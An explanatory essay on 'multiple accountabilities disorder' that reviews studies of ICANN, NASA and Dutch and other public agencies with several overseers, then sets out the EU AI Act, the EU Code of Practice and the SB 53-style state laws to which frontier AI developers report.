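# Multiple accountabilities disorder in overlapping frontier AI oversight

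## What multiple accountabilities disorder means

Multiple accountabilities disorder is a public administration term for the condition of an organisation that tries to satisfy several conflicting ideas of accountability and satisfies none of them. The political scientist Jonathan Koppell introduced it in *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005), an article about ICANN, the corporation that manages the internet's domain names. Other scholars have since used it for public agencies that answer to ministries, auditors, regulators and clients at once.

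The idea is now relevant to frontier developers, the small group of private companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They must report under European Union law and the laws of several US states, and they have also made voluntary commitments to governments. Some of these obligations and commitments cover the same conduct. If Koppell was right, adding overseers could make such a company less accountable. How far this concern applies depends on his exact claim, which is narrower than the label suggests.

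### Accountability as a relation

People use the word accountability loosely, and scholars are not much more precise. Schillemans and Bovens, in *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, complain that every new edited volume on the subject has its own definition, as does every chapter inside it. They separate two broad usages. In American writing especially, accountability is a virtue, close to being open, fair and responsible. British, continental European and Australian scholars more often mean a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to another party. That party can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The literature calls the other party a "forum", which means the same as "overseer".

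An accountability relation normally has three phases. When an inspectorate oversees a care home, for example, the home hands over its records of staffing, accidents and complaints in the information phase. In the debate phase, the inspectors ask why falls doubled in March, and the manager answers. In the consequences phase, the inspectors reach a judgment, and the home may receive approval, a public reprimand, a fine or an order to close. Schillemans and Bovens count rewards as well as sanctions, and informal penalties as well as formal ones. The definition requires that consequences be possible, so a home that sends its records to an office where nobody reads them has not been held to account.

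People worried about having several overseers long before Koppell coined his label. Around the start of the Second World War, two political scientists, Herman Finer and Carl Friedrich, argued over how a democracy should keep its officials in check. Finer wanted a single clear hierarchy in which politicians set the goals, officials carry them out, and misconduct brings substantial sanctions. Friedrich thought government had already grown too large and complex for that. He argued that officials were making policy as well as executing it, so a democracy also needed professional norms, a sense of personal responsibility and additional accountability mechanisms. Government has since moved in Friedrich's direction, at least in that most public bodies now explain themselves to more than one overseer. Koppell asked whether this harms them.

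### Koppell's five conceptions

Koppell sorted the existing meanings of accountability into five categories rather than defending one definition: transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. They correspond roughly to the following everyday questions.

| Conception | The test | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Did the organisation reveal what it did? | A restaurant posts its hygiene inspection result on the door. |
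| Liability | Did it pay a price for doing badly? | A builder whose wall collapses pays for the repair. |
| Controllability | Did it do what its superior told it to do? | A parks department closes a playground on the mayor's order. |
| Responsibility | Did it keep to the law and to professional standards? | A pharmacist refuses to hand over a drug without a valid prescription. |
| Responsiveness | Did it meet the needs or wishes of the people it serves? | A bus company adds a late service because night-shift workers asked for one. |

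Transparency and liability match the information and consequences phases of accountability fairly closely. Controllability, responsibility and responsiveness are standards by which an overseer might judge, and most conflicts arise among these three. Suppose a mayor orders a playground shut, the families nearby want it open, and a by-law requires a public hearing before any closure. The parks department can obey the mayor, please the families or wait for the hearing. Whichever it does, someone can accurately call it unaccountable by one of these standards.

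Koppell opens his article with questions such as what an organisation should do when the people it answers to disagree with each other, or when one of them demands something that its legal mandate forbids. He writes that the answer depends on which understanding of accountability one holds. Schillemans and Bovens place him among the writers who treat accountability as a virtue, so the conflict he describes is between standards. Different overseers may hold the different standards, but a single overseer can also hold two at once, as when a minister wants officials to follow instructions and also to exercise independent professional judgment.

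### The case of ICANN

The US government created the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) in 1998 as a nonprofit corporation under Californian law. ICANN coordinates the directory that turns a website's name into the numeric address a computer needs. There can be only one such directory, because with two, the same name could lead to different places. Weber and Gunnarson (2012), in *A Constitutional Solution for Internet Governance*, compare this to two travellers asking the way to Moscow and one of them ending up in Idaho. Having the only directory also gives ICANN considerable power, because a name it refuses or removes is, for practical purposes, absent from the internet. ICANN is a private body with something like a regulator's authority over a worldwide resource, and in its early years it held that authority under agreements with the US Department of Commerce.

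*You Got a Better Idea?*, Koppell's late 2012 essay for Zócalo Public Square, revisits the complaints about ICANN. Members of the US Congress attacked it for acting against American interests, while critics abroad attacked it for imposing American values. Others called it a tool of special interests. Some of its own directors objected that it kept changing its rules and was not open about what it did. Under the five conceptions of accountability, Congress was asking for controllability, foreign governments and ordinary users for responsiveness, and the dissenting directors for transparency and for responsibility, in the sense of keeping to the rules.

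ICANN's design encouraged all of these expectations. In *The End of the Experiment*, Palfrey (2004) described it as a combination of three models. It was a private corporation run from the top by a board of directors. It was also an open forum where participants were supposed to reach consensus from the bottom up, as the engineers who write internet standards do. And it was a regulator that owed fair representation to every affected group. Palfrey thought this combination had left ICANN without the legitimacy, authority or effectiveness it would have had under any one of the models.

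ICANN's conduct shifted accordingly. It tried direct elections for board members, an experiment in worldwide democracy among internet users that Palfrey judged a failure. It then replaced the elections with an advisory committee for users and a nominating committee. It restructured itself thoroughly in late 2002. Mueller (2009), in *ICANN, Inc.*, counted at least two bylaw changes a year over the organization's first decade.

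Koppell calls such movement oscillation. For a while, an organisation with the disorder follows the directives of its principals, the people formally entitled to instruct it, then turns its attention to its "customers", then turns back. Each turn disappoints the side that the organisation had been favouring. Schillemans and Bovens quote Koppell's summary of the result, "pleasing no one while trying to please everyone". Koppell expects that in the long run both overseers and constituents will be displeased and the organisation will struggle.

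Others who studied ICANN closely diagnosed the problem differently. Mueller saw a logic in its repeated restructuring. He thought ICANN was above all a corporation that wanted to survive and keep its autonomy, so it met each challenge to its legitimacy by offering the public another chance to comment. He distinguishes four ways of holding an organisation to account, which are voting its leaders out, taking one's business elsewhere, appealing to an outside authority that can reverse its decisions, and speaking up. ICANN gave people many chances to speak up, but it had no voting members, no competitor, and only weak outside legal control. In his view, participation had replaced accountability. Weber and Gunnarson likewise thought the core problem was that no mechanism could bind the board to its own commitments.

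On this reading, ICANN had plenty of information and debate but very few consequences. This is nearly the opposite of an organisation caught between demanding overseers, and it fits the known facts about as well as Koppell's diagnosis does. Both can be true, since an organisation facing contradictory demands that nobody can enforce has good reason to placate each party in turn.

ICANN continued to operate after the diagnosis. In 2009 a looser document, the Affirmation of Commitments, replaced its project agreement with the Commerce Department. ICANN later hired consultants from One World Trust (2014) to compare its accountability practices with those of similar organisations, and in 2016 the US government gave up its remaining stewardship role. *The crucial and contested global public good*, a later article on internet governance, describes ICANN's ombudsman, its formal procedure for asking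 the board to reconsider a decision, and its recurring reviews of accountability and transparency. It concludes that ICANN's form of governance, which includes companies, governments, engineers and civil society, is more transparent and accountable than control by governments alone. ICANN's model is still disputed, and CircleID's opinion piece *ICANN at a Crossroads* predicts that a new round of applications for domain endings will produce disappointed applicants and fresh attacks on the model.

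Koppell later judged ICANN less harshly than he had in 2005. In the Zócalo Public Square essay, he says it reached a stable equilibrium because it did a limited job, the powerful parties feared the alternatives more, and it adapted just enough to keep its constituencies "perhaps not happy but not overly unhappy". This weakens the step in the 2005 argument that treats universal complaint as evidence of dysfunction. When an organisation's overseers want opposite things, even a sensible compromise will leave all of them somewhat dissatisfied. A better sign of dysfunction would be damage to the work itself, such as decisions that nobody can take or policies that the organisation reverses before they have had time to operate.

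### What the claim is, and what supports it

Koppell argues in the article's abstract that "conflicting expectations borne of disparate conceptions of accountability undermine organizational effectiveness". An organisation does its job worse when it faces conflicting expectations, and Koppell adds that its failures may include failures of accountability itself.

That sentence does not mention the number of overseers. A company that sends the same audited accounts to its bank, its stock exchange and the tax office answers to three overseers who all want the figures to be true. A clerk whose only manager demands both speed and perfect accuracy cannot satisfy even one overseer. *Multiple accountability* means answering to several overseers for the same conduct, whether or not they agree. *Conflicting accountability* means answering to overseers whose expectations no single course of action can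 meet. Adding overseers makes conflict more likely, since each may bring a new standard, and it takes time and money even when they all agree. That burden is a real objection to adding overseers, but it is separate from Koppell's. Merging two identical reporting forms would address the burden but not his objection.

Koppell's 2005 article illustrates the disorder with a single case, ICANN. When he examined it, ICANN was about four years old, had an unusual legal form and a novel task, and was already notorious for controversy. Young organisations often reorganise for reasons unrelated to their overseers. With only this case, the article cannot compare ICANN with a body that faced equally contradictory demands and coped, or with one whose overseers agreed but which floundered anyway. Koppell later studied twenty-five global rule-making organisations in *World Rule* (2010), from the World Trade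 Organization to the Forest Stewardship Council, though he was mainly concerned with how such bodies build authority and keep their legitimacy while satisfying the constituencies they depend on. Other researchers have tested his claim on ordinary public agencies.

### Seven expected effects

Schillemans and Bovens reviewed the literature and found seven harms that scholars have predicted for organisations with several overseers, including multiple accountabilities disorder.

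- **Conflicting expectations:** managers cannot combine the overseers' demands, rank them, or guess which will matter most.
- **Transaction and opportunity costs:** reports and meetings take money, and they take the time of the senior people who have least of it.
- **Negativism:** overseers compete to find fault, and managers stop taking the risks that improvement requires.
- **Blame games:** when something goes wrong, each party uses the presence of the others to pass the responsibility on.
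- **Multiple accountabilities disorder:** the weight of contradictory demands paralyses the organisation or sets it swinging between them.
- **Loss of control:** the demands cancel out, and the organisation gains room to do as it likes.
- **Symbolic accountability:** the extra arrangements change nothing and become ritual.

Costs belong mainly to the information phase. Conflicting expectations, negativism and blame games arise in the debate phase, and the remaining three concern consequences. Blame games draw on what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. When many people each contributed a little to a bad outcome, it is often impossible to find one person whose share was large enough to justify blaming them for it.

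Loss of control deserves more attention than its place in the list suggests, because it reverses Koppell's account, in which the organisation suffers from having many overseers. Political scientists who study delegation have long argued that the organisation may benefit, since every additional principal makes an agent harder to control. It can ally with the most sympathetic overseer or look for new ones. Schillemans and Bovens cite the international relations scholar Robert Keohane, who observed that open defiance is difficult in a democratic age and that a cleverer course is to increase the number of principals until accountability erodes.

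These predictions are hard to reconcile. If the combined demands are heavy enough, the organisation should become paralysed; if they offset one another, it should become freer; if they have no force, nothing should change. A critic of multiple accountability can therefore count paralysis, excessive freedom or the absence of any effect as confirmation. To learn anything from a particular case, one has to decide beforehand which of the three to expect and what the organisation would look like if none of them had happened. Schillemans and Bovens gathered the predictions from other authors' arguments, many of them theoretical, in order to test them. They suspected that redundancy, the duplication of checks so that one can catch what another misses, might do some good.

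### The question for frontier AI

A frontier developer that sends much the same safety information to several governments has multiple accountabilities. These conflict only when meeting one overseer's expectation means failing another's, as would happen if one wanted a dangerous finding published and another wanted it kept secret. Shared forms and common deadlines can eliminate duplicate reporting, but they can't resolve a conflict, because somebody still has to choose which expectation to meet.

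The outcome most worth fearing in this field is box-ticking, in which a company produces the required documents without changing the decisions that determine risk. Of the seven effects, this is closest to symbolic accountability, and transaction costs would likely accompany it. A developer could fall into box-ticking without ever alternating between the demands of different overseers, as ICANN did. More paperwork doesn't prove that a company is box-ticking, because having to write down how it tests a model for dangerous abilities, and defend the answer to a sceptical official, may lead it to test the model properly. Better evidence would be whether developers change how they train, test, secure and release their models as the documents accumulate. The question for AI is therefore whether overlapping duties lead frontier developers to produce more documents while doing less to reduce risk.

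## What studies of public organisations found

Koppell built his argument on one organisation. Other researchers have studied a space agency, Dutch public bodies, several hundred agency heads and groups of civil servants, and most found less damage than he did. Public agencies with several overseers usually cope. When trouble arises, it stems more from disagreement among the overseers than from their number. Nearly all of this evidence concerns government bodies, though, and a private company lacks some of the things that kept those bodies' problems mild.

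### The Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers blamed a failed seal in one of the booster rockets and a flawed decision to launch. Romzek and Dubnick (1987), in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, thought the commission had looked too narrowly at technical and managerial causes. They asked what had shaped NASA's management in the first place, and answered that the agency was trying to satisfy several kinds of expectation at once. They distinguished four kinds of accountability that public bodies use to handle such expectations:

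- **Bureaucratic:** staff answer to superiors, who give instructions and check the results.
- **Legal:** an outside authority sets binding obligations and enforces them.
- **Professional:** managers defer to experts, who answer to the standards of their field.
- **Political:** the organisation responds to constituencies such as Congress, the president and the public.

A NASA engineer who objects that a seal may fail in cold weather is acting on professional accountability. A manager who worries about the number of flights promised to Congress is acting on political accountability, and a colleague who checks that every contractor has filed the right form is acting on bureaucratic accountability. Romzek and Dubnick saw a difficulty in this because all three concerns are legitimate. They argued that NASA's strength in the 1960s was its reliance on professional standards, and that the later pursuit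 of political and bureaucratic accountability distracted it from them. They added that the reforms under way after the Challenger accident took NASA further from the professional approach and were as likely to worsen its dilemmas as to improve its performance.

In Romzek and Dubnick's account, NASA let some demands crowd out a standard that mattered more, whereas Koppell saw ICANN swing between trying to satisfy different critics. An organisation in NASA's position can look thoroughly accountable, because it completes the paperwork its superiors require and delivers what politicians want, such as launches. The loss of the more important standard may stay hidden until something fails.

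The evidence is a single case, which drew attention because it ended in disaster. The shuttle had flown twenty-four times before under broadly similar pressures without losing a crew, so those pressures cannot fully explain the accident. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan looked beyond the familiar account of managers who ignored warnings to keep to a schedule. She stressed that knowledge was held in separate units that tended towards secrecy, and that people at NASA had grown used to test results that should have alarmed them. She concluded that the accident came from mistake, not misconduct.

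The disagreement matters for anyone deciding whether to add overseers. If Romzek and Dubnick are right, NASA needed some protection from outside demands so that its engineers could apply their own standards. But if Vaughan is right, those standards had slipped, and an outsider without the agency's habits might have noticed what insiders no longer saw.

### Dutch agencies with an extra overseer

From the late 1980s the Dutch government gave several large agencies boards of commissioners, modelled on the supervisory boards of private corporations. These agencies then answered to both their parent ministry and a board for the same plans, budgets and results. Schillemans and Bovens studied five of them to look for the seven effects that other scholars had predicted. The five were the Forest Authority, the Land Registry, the Vaccine Institute and two social security bodies, which employed between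 400 and almost 20,000 people. The research drew on minutes, annual plans, audits, letters to parliament, and about 90 interviews with agency managers, board members and ministry officials. Two of the boards could hire and fire the agency's managers and set its budget, while the other three mostly gave advice.

| Expected effect | What appeared in the five agencies |
|---|---|
| Transaction and opportunity costs | Little money, but a noticeable demand on senior people's time |
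| Conflicting expectations | More expectations, which the agencies balanced without great strain |
| Negativism | No trace |
| Blame games | Present, with ministries, boards and agencies all taking part |
| Multiple accountabilities disorder | Absent |
| Loss of control | Some weak evidence |
| Symbolic accountability | A constant risk, and partly a fact |

Board members' fees totalled around 100,000 euros a year, less than a sixth of what the agency's executives earned. Members spent 50 to 100 hours a year on the work, mostly reading documents the agency had already written for other purposes. Time was scarcer than money, because only an agency's most senior officials could deal with the board. One secretary said some documents came round three times, for the agency's management, for the ministry and finally for the board, by which point "we may be quite through with it".

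The boards were friendly overseers. They judged an agency by experience, common sense and the agency's own plans, and managers called the discussions open and sympathetic. This explains why the predicted fault-finding never appeared and why expectations seldom clashed. It also meant that the boards made few demands of their own. The people interviewed insisted that boards had influence but struggled to give a convincing example, and boards hardly ever used their formal sanctions. Schillemans and Bovens thought it too harsh to call the boards merely symbolic. They suggest that boards discuss plans before managers finish them, so their influence doesn't appear in the record. That may well be true, though a purely ceremonial board would leave much the same record.

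Three of the five agencies went through public political crises during the research, and ministries sometimes used the boards to deflect blame from themselves. One ministry official admitted that a letter to parliament had blamed a board for a failure it did not cause. Boards and agencies agreed with each other that the ministry caused many of their problems by writing complicated laws and cutting budgets.

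Board members usually took the agency's side against the ministry that had appointed them. "I am not here to help the minister," one said. Managers valued them as ambassadors, and ministry officials recognised them as part of the agency's lobby. Ministries had begun to lose control, as theorists of delegation predict, but the loss was limited. In every conflict between ministry and board that the research uncovered, the ministry won. In one case, an agency felt that its ministry was forcing it into a risky investment. The agency needed its board's approval, which the board gave despite clearly opposing the purchase.

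Schillemans and Bovens attribute the mild results to this clear ranking of overseers. Contradictory demands were uncommon in these agencies, and when they did occur, one party had the power to settle the matter. This makes the study a limited test of Koppell's account. It shows that an organisation can gain an overseer without falling into the disorder, but not what happens when two overseers of similar strength want opposite things.

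The arrangement also had benefits. Ministry officials regarded the boards as an early warning system, and one said the ministry would treat a board's negative opinion as a very serious signal. At the Forest Authority, two overseers asked different questions about the same conduct. Parliament had ordered the agency to maintain a nature reserve without human intervention, and in cold winters large numbers of cattle and wild horses died there. The agency had to explain the deaths to the minister. Its board accepted the policy of leaving nature alone and pressed the agency to find better ways of winning public acceptance for it. Parliament's order had created the conflict between leaving the animals alone and answering for their deaths, and the board gave the agency a place to work on it.

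Schillemans extended the work to nine Dutch agencies in *Redundant Accountability* (2010), which covers professional evaluations as well as boards. Having to explain the same aspects of their behaviour to several overseers burdened the agencies. But the overlap made it more likely that one overseer would discover unwanted behaviour, and it made ministries less dependent on what an agency chose to tell them. It also allowed the system to take account of contradictory but legitimate values. Like the study of five agencies, this was qualitative research in one country, and the two studies share a researcher, so it adds breadth more than independent confirmation.

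A later study, *Incorporating Public Values Through Multiple Accountability* (2021), followed the Dutch National Health Care Institute, an independent regulator, as it worked on quality rules for emergency care. Researchers observed the process, read the documents and interviewed participants. They found that having several overseers made the process less efficient. They also found that the multiple accountability had come from the overseers' strategic dealings with one another, so no one had fully designed it.

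### Agency heads in seven countries

Case studies do not show how common conflict is. For *Conflictual Accountability*, Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021) surveyed the heads of national agencies about this in Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They invited 1,096 agency heads in 2017 and received 661 responses, of which 496 were complete. The complete responses came from 45 per cent of those invited, ranging from 28 per cent in the United Kingdom to 60 per cent in Denmark. In the three countries where the researchers compared respondents with non-respondents, they found no significant difference in gender or agency size.

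The survey measured the number of overseers separately from the conflict between them. Each agency head named the agency's most important task, rated how much each of 18 possible overseers mattered to it, and said whether the relevant ones held mostly similar or mostly different views about the task. Almost every head reported many relevant overseers, and the parent ministry was the most important. Almost half said their overseers held different views, slightly more than half said their overseers broadly agreed, and few placed themselves in between. Heads of regulatory agencies and of larger agencies reported more conflict.

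This is the clearest evidence that multiple accountability and conflicting accountability are separate. If having many overseers always produced contradictory demands, nearly all of these agency heads should have reported them.

Schillemans and colleagues compared the two groups on four kinds of behaviour, controlling for country, agency type and task. Conflict made a small but statistically significant difference to the four taken together, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation (partial eta squared = .043).

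| Behaviour, as the agency head reported it | F(1, 406) | p | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the official who represents the ministry in formal meetings | 15.99 | < .001 | 3.8% |
| Importance the head attaches to understanding all sides of an issue | 10.26 | .001 | 2.5% |
| Frequency of meetings with outside stakeholders | 4.51 | .034 | 1.1% |
| Frequency of the ministry's requests for information | 4.48 | .035 | 1.1% |

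The F value compares the gap between the two groups with the variation within them. The p value is the probability of a gap at least that large if conflict made no difference. The last column is calculated from the F values. All four behaviours were more pronounced where heads saw conflict, but the p values for stakeholder meetings and information requests are only just below the usual threshold of .05.

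In agencies with conflicting overseers, the ministry sends more senior people and asks more questions, while the agency head spends more time with outsiders and works harder to understand every side. These agencies seem to have intensified their relationships with both principals and customers at once, whereas Koppell expected an organisation to alternate between the two. Schillemans and colleagues see this partly as a struggle in which the ministry tries to tighten control and the agency builds support elsewhere, but they also think it probably leads to better-informed decisions. Hwang and Han's *Public caseworkers' strategies coping with accountability demands* (2017) gives small-scale support to the idea that decisions become better informed. They asked 28 child welfare caseworkers in Virginia how they coped with conflicting requirements, and found that the pressure encouraged them to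 discuss more and gather more information.

Schillemans and colleagues warn against reading the survey as proof that conflict causes these behaviours. The influence could run the other way, since an agency head who suddenly finds the minister at routine meetings may conclude that the overseers disagree. They consider it more plausible that political prominence causes both, because an agency in the news attracts competing opinions as well as ministers. The higher levels of conflict among large agencies and regulators would fit this explanation.

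The survey had other limits. Agency heads reported on the ministry's behaviour as well as their own, and each answered only once, so the survey could not have detected an agency that swung between overseers over several years. It also measured activity rather than performance, so it did not test Koppell's claim that conflicting expectations undermine effectiveness. An agency can hold more meetings and read more reports and still decide badly. Because almost nobody in the sample had a single overseer, the survey could not show what difference the number of overseers makes.

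### Experiments with civil servants

Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, gave 270 Dutch regulators vignettes, short descriptions of realistic work situations. The experiment independently varied whether the regulator faced one overseer or several and whether the demands conflicted, which a survey of existing agencies cannot do. A single overseer could also make contradictory demands.

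Both conditions affected how likely the regulators were to ask for help and to procrastinate, though conflicting demands had the stronger effect. Conflict was also the main problem in the survey, but the experiment gives better grounds for a causal claim because the researchers created the conflict themselves. It also provides evidence, which the survey could not, that the number of overseers has some effect of its own and can change how an official goes about a decision even when the overseers agree.

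Procrastination resembles a mild form of the paralysis that Koppell's critics and followers both discuss. But the experiment recorded what individuals thought they would do in an imagined situation, and an organisation has resources that an individual lacks. It can assign a separate team to satisfy each overseer, take legal advice, or ask the overseers to talk to each other. The experiment therefore identifies a pressure on the people inside an organisation but does not show that the organisation as a whole will give way to it.

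Officials who cannot satisfy all their overseers have to decide whom to satisfy first. Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2022), in *Management of Multiple Accountabilities Through Setting Priorities*, studied that choice among civil servants in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. They used a conjoint experiment, in which the civil servants chose between competing overseers that differed in several features at once, so that the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected the choice. The threat of a sanction was consistently the most important influence. An overseer's expertise and its relationship with the official mattered only in some contexts.

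This fits what happened in the Dutch agencies, where the ministry could enforce its will and the boards could not. It may also help explain how an organisation comes to neglect its professional standards, since the standards themselves carry no power to cut budgets or dismiss staff. An official who ranks overseers by their power to punish is acting sensibly from his own point of view, but that ranking serves the public only if the overseer with the heaviest penalties is also asking the most important question.

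An overseer that cannot impose penalties can still affect the decisions of the people who answer to it, if they have another reason to care. *Making nonpunitive accountability matter* (Schillemans and Aleksovska, 2025) studied this situation in a conjoint experiment with administrative leaders in Denmark (N = 761). On Accountable Governance, the website of their research group at Utrecht University, Schillemans and Aleksovska report that two motives together explained the leaders' choices. One was extrinsic, a concern with what the leader stood to gain or lose, and the other was relational, a concern for the relationship with the overseer.

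### What carries over to private companies

Frontier developers differ from the bodies in these studies in ways that affect the findings unevenly.

The ministry selected the Dutch agencies' board members and could push its decisions through, so everybody knew who would prevail when overseers disagreed. A company that operates internationally has no authority above its overseers to settle incompatible demands. For example, neither the European Union nor a US state can overrule the other. The mild results from the Netherlands are thus weak evidence about such companies, because they lack the condition that Schillemans and Bovens credit for those results.

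A company can choose between conflicting demands by comparing what each would cost it, whereas a social security agency has to weigh speed, legality and fairness without a common measure. A company is therefore less likely to drift between overseers as ICANN did. It is probably also more inclined to rank its overseers by the penalties they can impose, and to give the weaker ones whatever is cheapest to produce. If so, loss of control and symbolic accountability are greater concerns in companies than Koppell's disorder.

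The profit motive can also add to the conflict. In *Serving Many Masters* (2017), Thomann, Hupe and Sager compared public and private food safety inspectors in Switzerland, looking for combinations of circumstances that created dilemmas rather than single causes. Inspectors working for profit could face more dilemmas than public ones. In some circumstances they had particular difficulty reconciling pressure to apply the rules with market incentives and clients' wishes. One possible reason is that the businesses they must hold to the rules may also be their firm's customers.

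In *Torn between state and market*, Thomann, Lieberherr and Ingold (2016) re-examined seven existing case studies of private and partly private bodies carrying out public policy, and found the same tension more widely. They argue that the conflict between what the state expects and what the market rewards is crucial to how well such bodies perform. Its effect depends on how ambiguous the policy's goals are, the accountability arrangements, and how far the body mixes public and private features. Seven cases are too few to show how large the effect is.

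These private bodies are only partly comparable to a frontier developer. A food inspector applies public rules to someone else's kitchen, whereas a developer is mainly the party that the rules are meant to restrain. The two are more alike when a developer tests its own models against a safety framework it wrote, because it is then doing part of the inspector's work on its own product. Swiss veterinarians are in a similar position under the country's rules on animal medicines. They implement the rules, must obey them, and have an economic interest in the outcome. A developer that tests its own models would face commercial pressure even if governments reconciled their demands.

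Public bodies evidently look for outside allies, as companies do, but companies have more freedom to lobby. The Dutch agencies used their boards as ambassadors, and agency heads in the seven-country survey met outside stakeholders more often when their overseers disagreed. A ministry can usually stop an agency's campaign, whereas a company can oppose a bill in public, pay for advertising or challenge a rule in court. The survey's finding that organisations build outside support under conflicting accountability therefore seems likely to hold for companies, and probably more strongly.

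The studies of public organisations include no real counterpart to a company withdrawing from a jurisdiction. A social security agency cannot stop paying benefits in a region because it dislikes an overseer there, but a company can keep a product out of a jurisdiction or threaten to. Doing so can resolve a conflict between two governments without satisfying both. The threat may make a government more cautious about what it asks for, particularly if its market is small. It is less useful against a government with a large market, since leaving would cost the company a great deal of revenue and the government may be able to exclude the product itself.

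The experimental findings probably apply best to companies, since they concern how people act under pressure more than the legal form of their employer. A compliance officer who receives contradictory instructions may well delay or ask for help, as the Dutch regulators did, and has at least as much reason as a civil servant to attend first to whoever can impose a fine. This is still an inference, because all the participants were public employees. Company staff may care less about an overseer's good opinion, or be quicker to decide based on cost.

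Researchers could test these guesses by following demands inside a company. *Patterns of Coping With Inconsistent Demands in Public Service Delivery* does this at three utility companies that each answer to several regulators. It starts from the possibility that inconsistent regulatory objectives cause persistent non-compliance. The researchers traced the regulators' norms and interventions down each company's hierarchy, interviewing and observing managers, planners and operators to learn when, where and how people resolved the inconsistencies. A study of a frontier developer would need similar access, because the developer's published reports can show what it told each overseer but are unlikely to show which demand an engineer or manager set aside when they had to choose.

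## Which bodies frontier AI developers report to

A frontier developer has to consult several statutes, a code of practice and a series of voluntary promises to work out which of its overseers would win a dispute, whereas officials at the Dutch agencies already knew this about theirs. As of December 2026, two binding regimes are in force, the European Union's and California's, and the laws of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Oversight by the US federal government, by the United Kingdom and under international arrangements depends on companies agreeing to take part. Few of the bodies cover all three phases of accountability, from information to consequences.

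### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company has its headquarters. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those so capable that a failure or misuse could harm people across the whole market. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that a particular model above this threshold does not, and the European Commission can add models below it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

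Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect it against theft. The developer must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. These duties began on 2 August 2025.

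The Act does not define undue delay in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides that sort of detail. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies have to satisfy the Commission some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

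Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. For each model, it also writes a report on the risks it examined, the tests it ran, the protections it added and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. It normally gives the AI Office this report by the day the model goes on the market.

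The Code sets different deadlines for incidents according to the harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run a copy of it;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

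The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that.

The public sees much less. Signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only to the extent that this helps assess or reduce systemic risk, and the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets.

For the first year the AI Office could receive documents but could not punish companies. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model through its interface or source code, and order the company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not itself an offence, but the Commission must take such commitments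 into account when it sets a fine. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU has assigned information, questioning and consequences to one institution, while the American states have divided these functions and left some out.

### What the three state laws share

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and was the model for laws in New York and Illinois (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's lawmakers had passed their own version in 2025, but the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces it with a text close to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common regulatory template, and most of the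 wording is identical across the three laws.

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European one, so fewer models qualify. Mondaq (2026) reported that only a handful did in July 2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Anybody who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and it must provide most of the required documents.

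The laws concentrate on catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harmed many people one at a time with bad medical advice would fall outside this definition, though such harm could count as a serious incident in Europe.

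A large developer owes the following documents under each law:

- **A frontier AI framework**, the states' term for a safety framework. It covers ten topics, among them the danger thresholds the company uses, its protections, its use of outside evaluators, and the security of unreleased models. The company publishes it, reviews it at least once a year, and explains any material change within 30 days.
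- **A transparency report** for each new or substantially modified model, which the company publishes by the time of release. It gives basic facts about the model and summarises the risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model, can serve as this report.
- **A summary of risks from internal use**, normally every three months. It goes confidentially to a state agency and covers models that the developer uses itself, including ones that outsiders may never see.

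Smaller frontier developers only have to provide the basic part of the transparency report, report incidents, and avoid misleading anyone about catastrophic risk. The main penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't face those fines.

The states can penalise a large developer for failing to follow the framework it wrote for itself, but they do not prescribe how safe a model must be. If a company promises to delay release until a named test shows a result below a stated limit, the state can check whether it did so, whereas it would be much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate measures".

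The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model, outside a test designed to provoke it, that undermines its developer's monitoring and materially raises catastrophic risk. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A thief could therefore copy a frontier model without triggering an incident report in any of the three states, while a signatory of the European Code would have to report the theft to the AI Office within five days.

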